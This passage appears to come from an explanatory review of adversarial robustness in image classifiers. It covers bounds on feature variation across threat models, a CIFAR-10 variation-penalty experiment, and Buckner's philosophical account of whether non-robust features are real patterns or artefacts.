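For linear features and norm balls, a function of a feature's variation under one threat model, S, can bound its variation under another, T. A linear feature's variation across a norm ball is twice the radius times the dual norm of its weights. On CIFAR-10, going from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can therefore multiply the variation by at most about 3.5. No such limit exists if S contains only the unmodified image, because every feature then has zero variation under S and could vary by any amount under T. The learner therefore does not need a list of the changes in T, but any guarantee still depends on how T relates to S.

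The paper also tested a training penalty on variation. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, then tested against larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised its union accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 82.83% to 72.91%. Features that vary less under one set of perturbations evidently tend to vary less under some others, but the penalty did not recover most of the accuracy lost to the attacks.

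Recent work still depends on a choice of radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) presents a single network that adapts to many perturbation sizes, including sizes absent from its training. The network needs the size as an input, however, and the paper leaves the case where the size is unknown to future work.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Two of the candidate definitions depend on what people notice or how they label pictures. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) questions whether science should give human perception this role. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an object is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the observations alone don't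 explain why people expect emeralds to be green in the future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track. Buckner replies that other properties may be just as good for prediction, and that neural networks may have found some of them.

Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean "incomprehensible to humans", as the abstract by Ilyas and colleagues suggests. Mouton and colleagues also describe robust features as ones that stay recognisable after a small perturbation, although their formal definition concerns only the label and the perturbation. Surviving a set of changes is different from being a real pattern. The shop logo survives most of the sets above, but nobody can learn anything about bicycles from it.

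Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, to signal and noise to decide which invisible features are real. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the light source is, so it isn't noise, but its shape comes from the lens as much as from the scene. On one of Buckner's cycling routes, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly brought on a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. The non-robust features that networks use may also be artefacts of the networks' own processing.

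Non-robust features may be real patterns that people cannot see. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. If a feature is robust when imperceptible changes cannot alter it, the plumage pattern is robust by a bird's standards but not by a person's, because a change to those contrasts would be obvious to the bird and invisible to the person.

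Whether something is an artefact can also depend on its purpose. Lens flares are usually defects, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film. Buckner therefore proposes ways to investigate rather than a single definition. One is to classify useful non-robust features and find out which design choices produce them. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images to one setting in the networks that made them, and could then reduce the patterns.

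Another approach is triangulation, which means looking for the same feature with several different methods. A feature that appears in many kinds of network is less likely to come from one network's design. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive but unfamiliar features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. The features in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues partly pass this test, since new networks learned useful patterns from perturbations made with another network. But triangulation cannot expose an accident of data collection, because every network trained on the bicycle photographs would find the logo.

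Buckner's last proposal is to intervene on the feature and see what else changes, though he allows that this may be too strict for some sciences. Removing the logo from a photograph of a bicycle doesn't change the bicycle. For fine texture, the result depends on where one intervenes. Erasing the texture from a photograph of a bird doesn't change the bird, but altering the feather structure that produces it might affect how the bird flies.

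His main example is protein folding, where networks may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. No person can judge by eye whether a change to such a chain is small, so a definition based on imperceptible changes can't be applied. Laboratory measurements can still supply the true label. If researchers could produce a chosen fold by altering one of these patterns, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real, even if nobody could see it and an adversary could easily reverse it.
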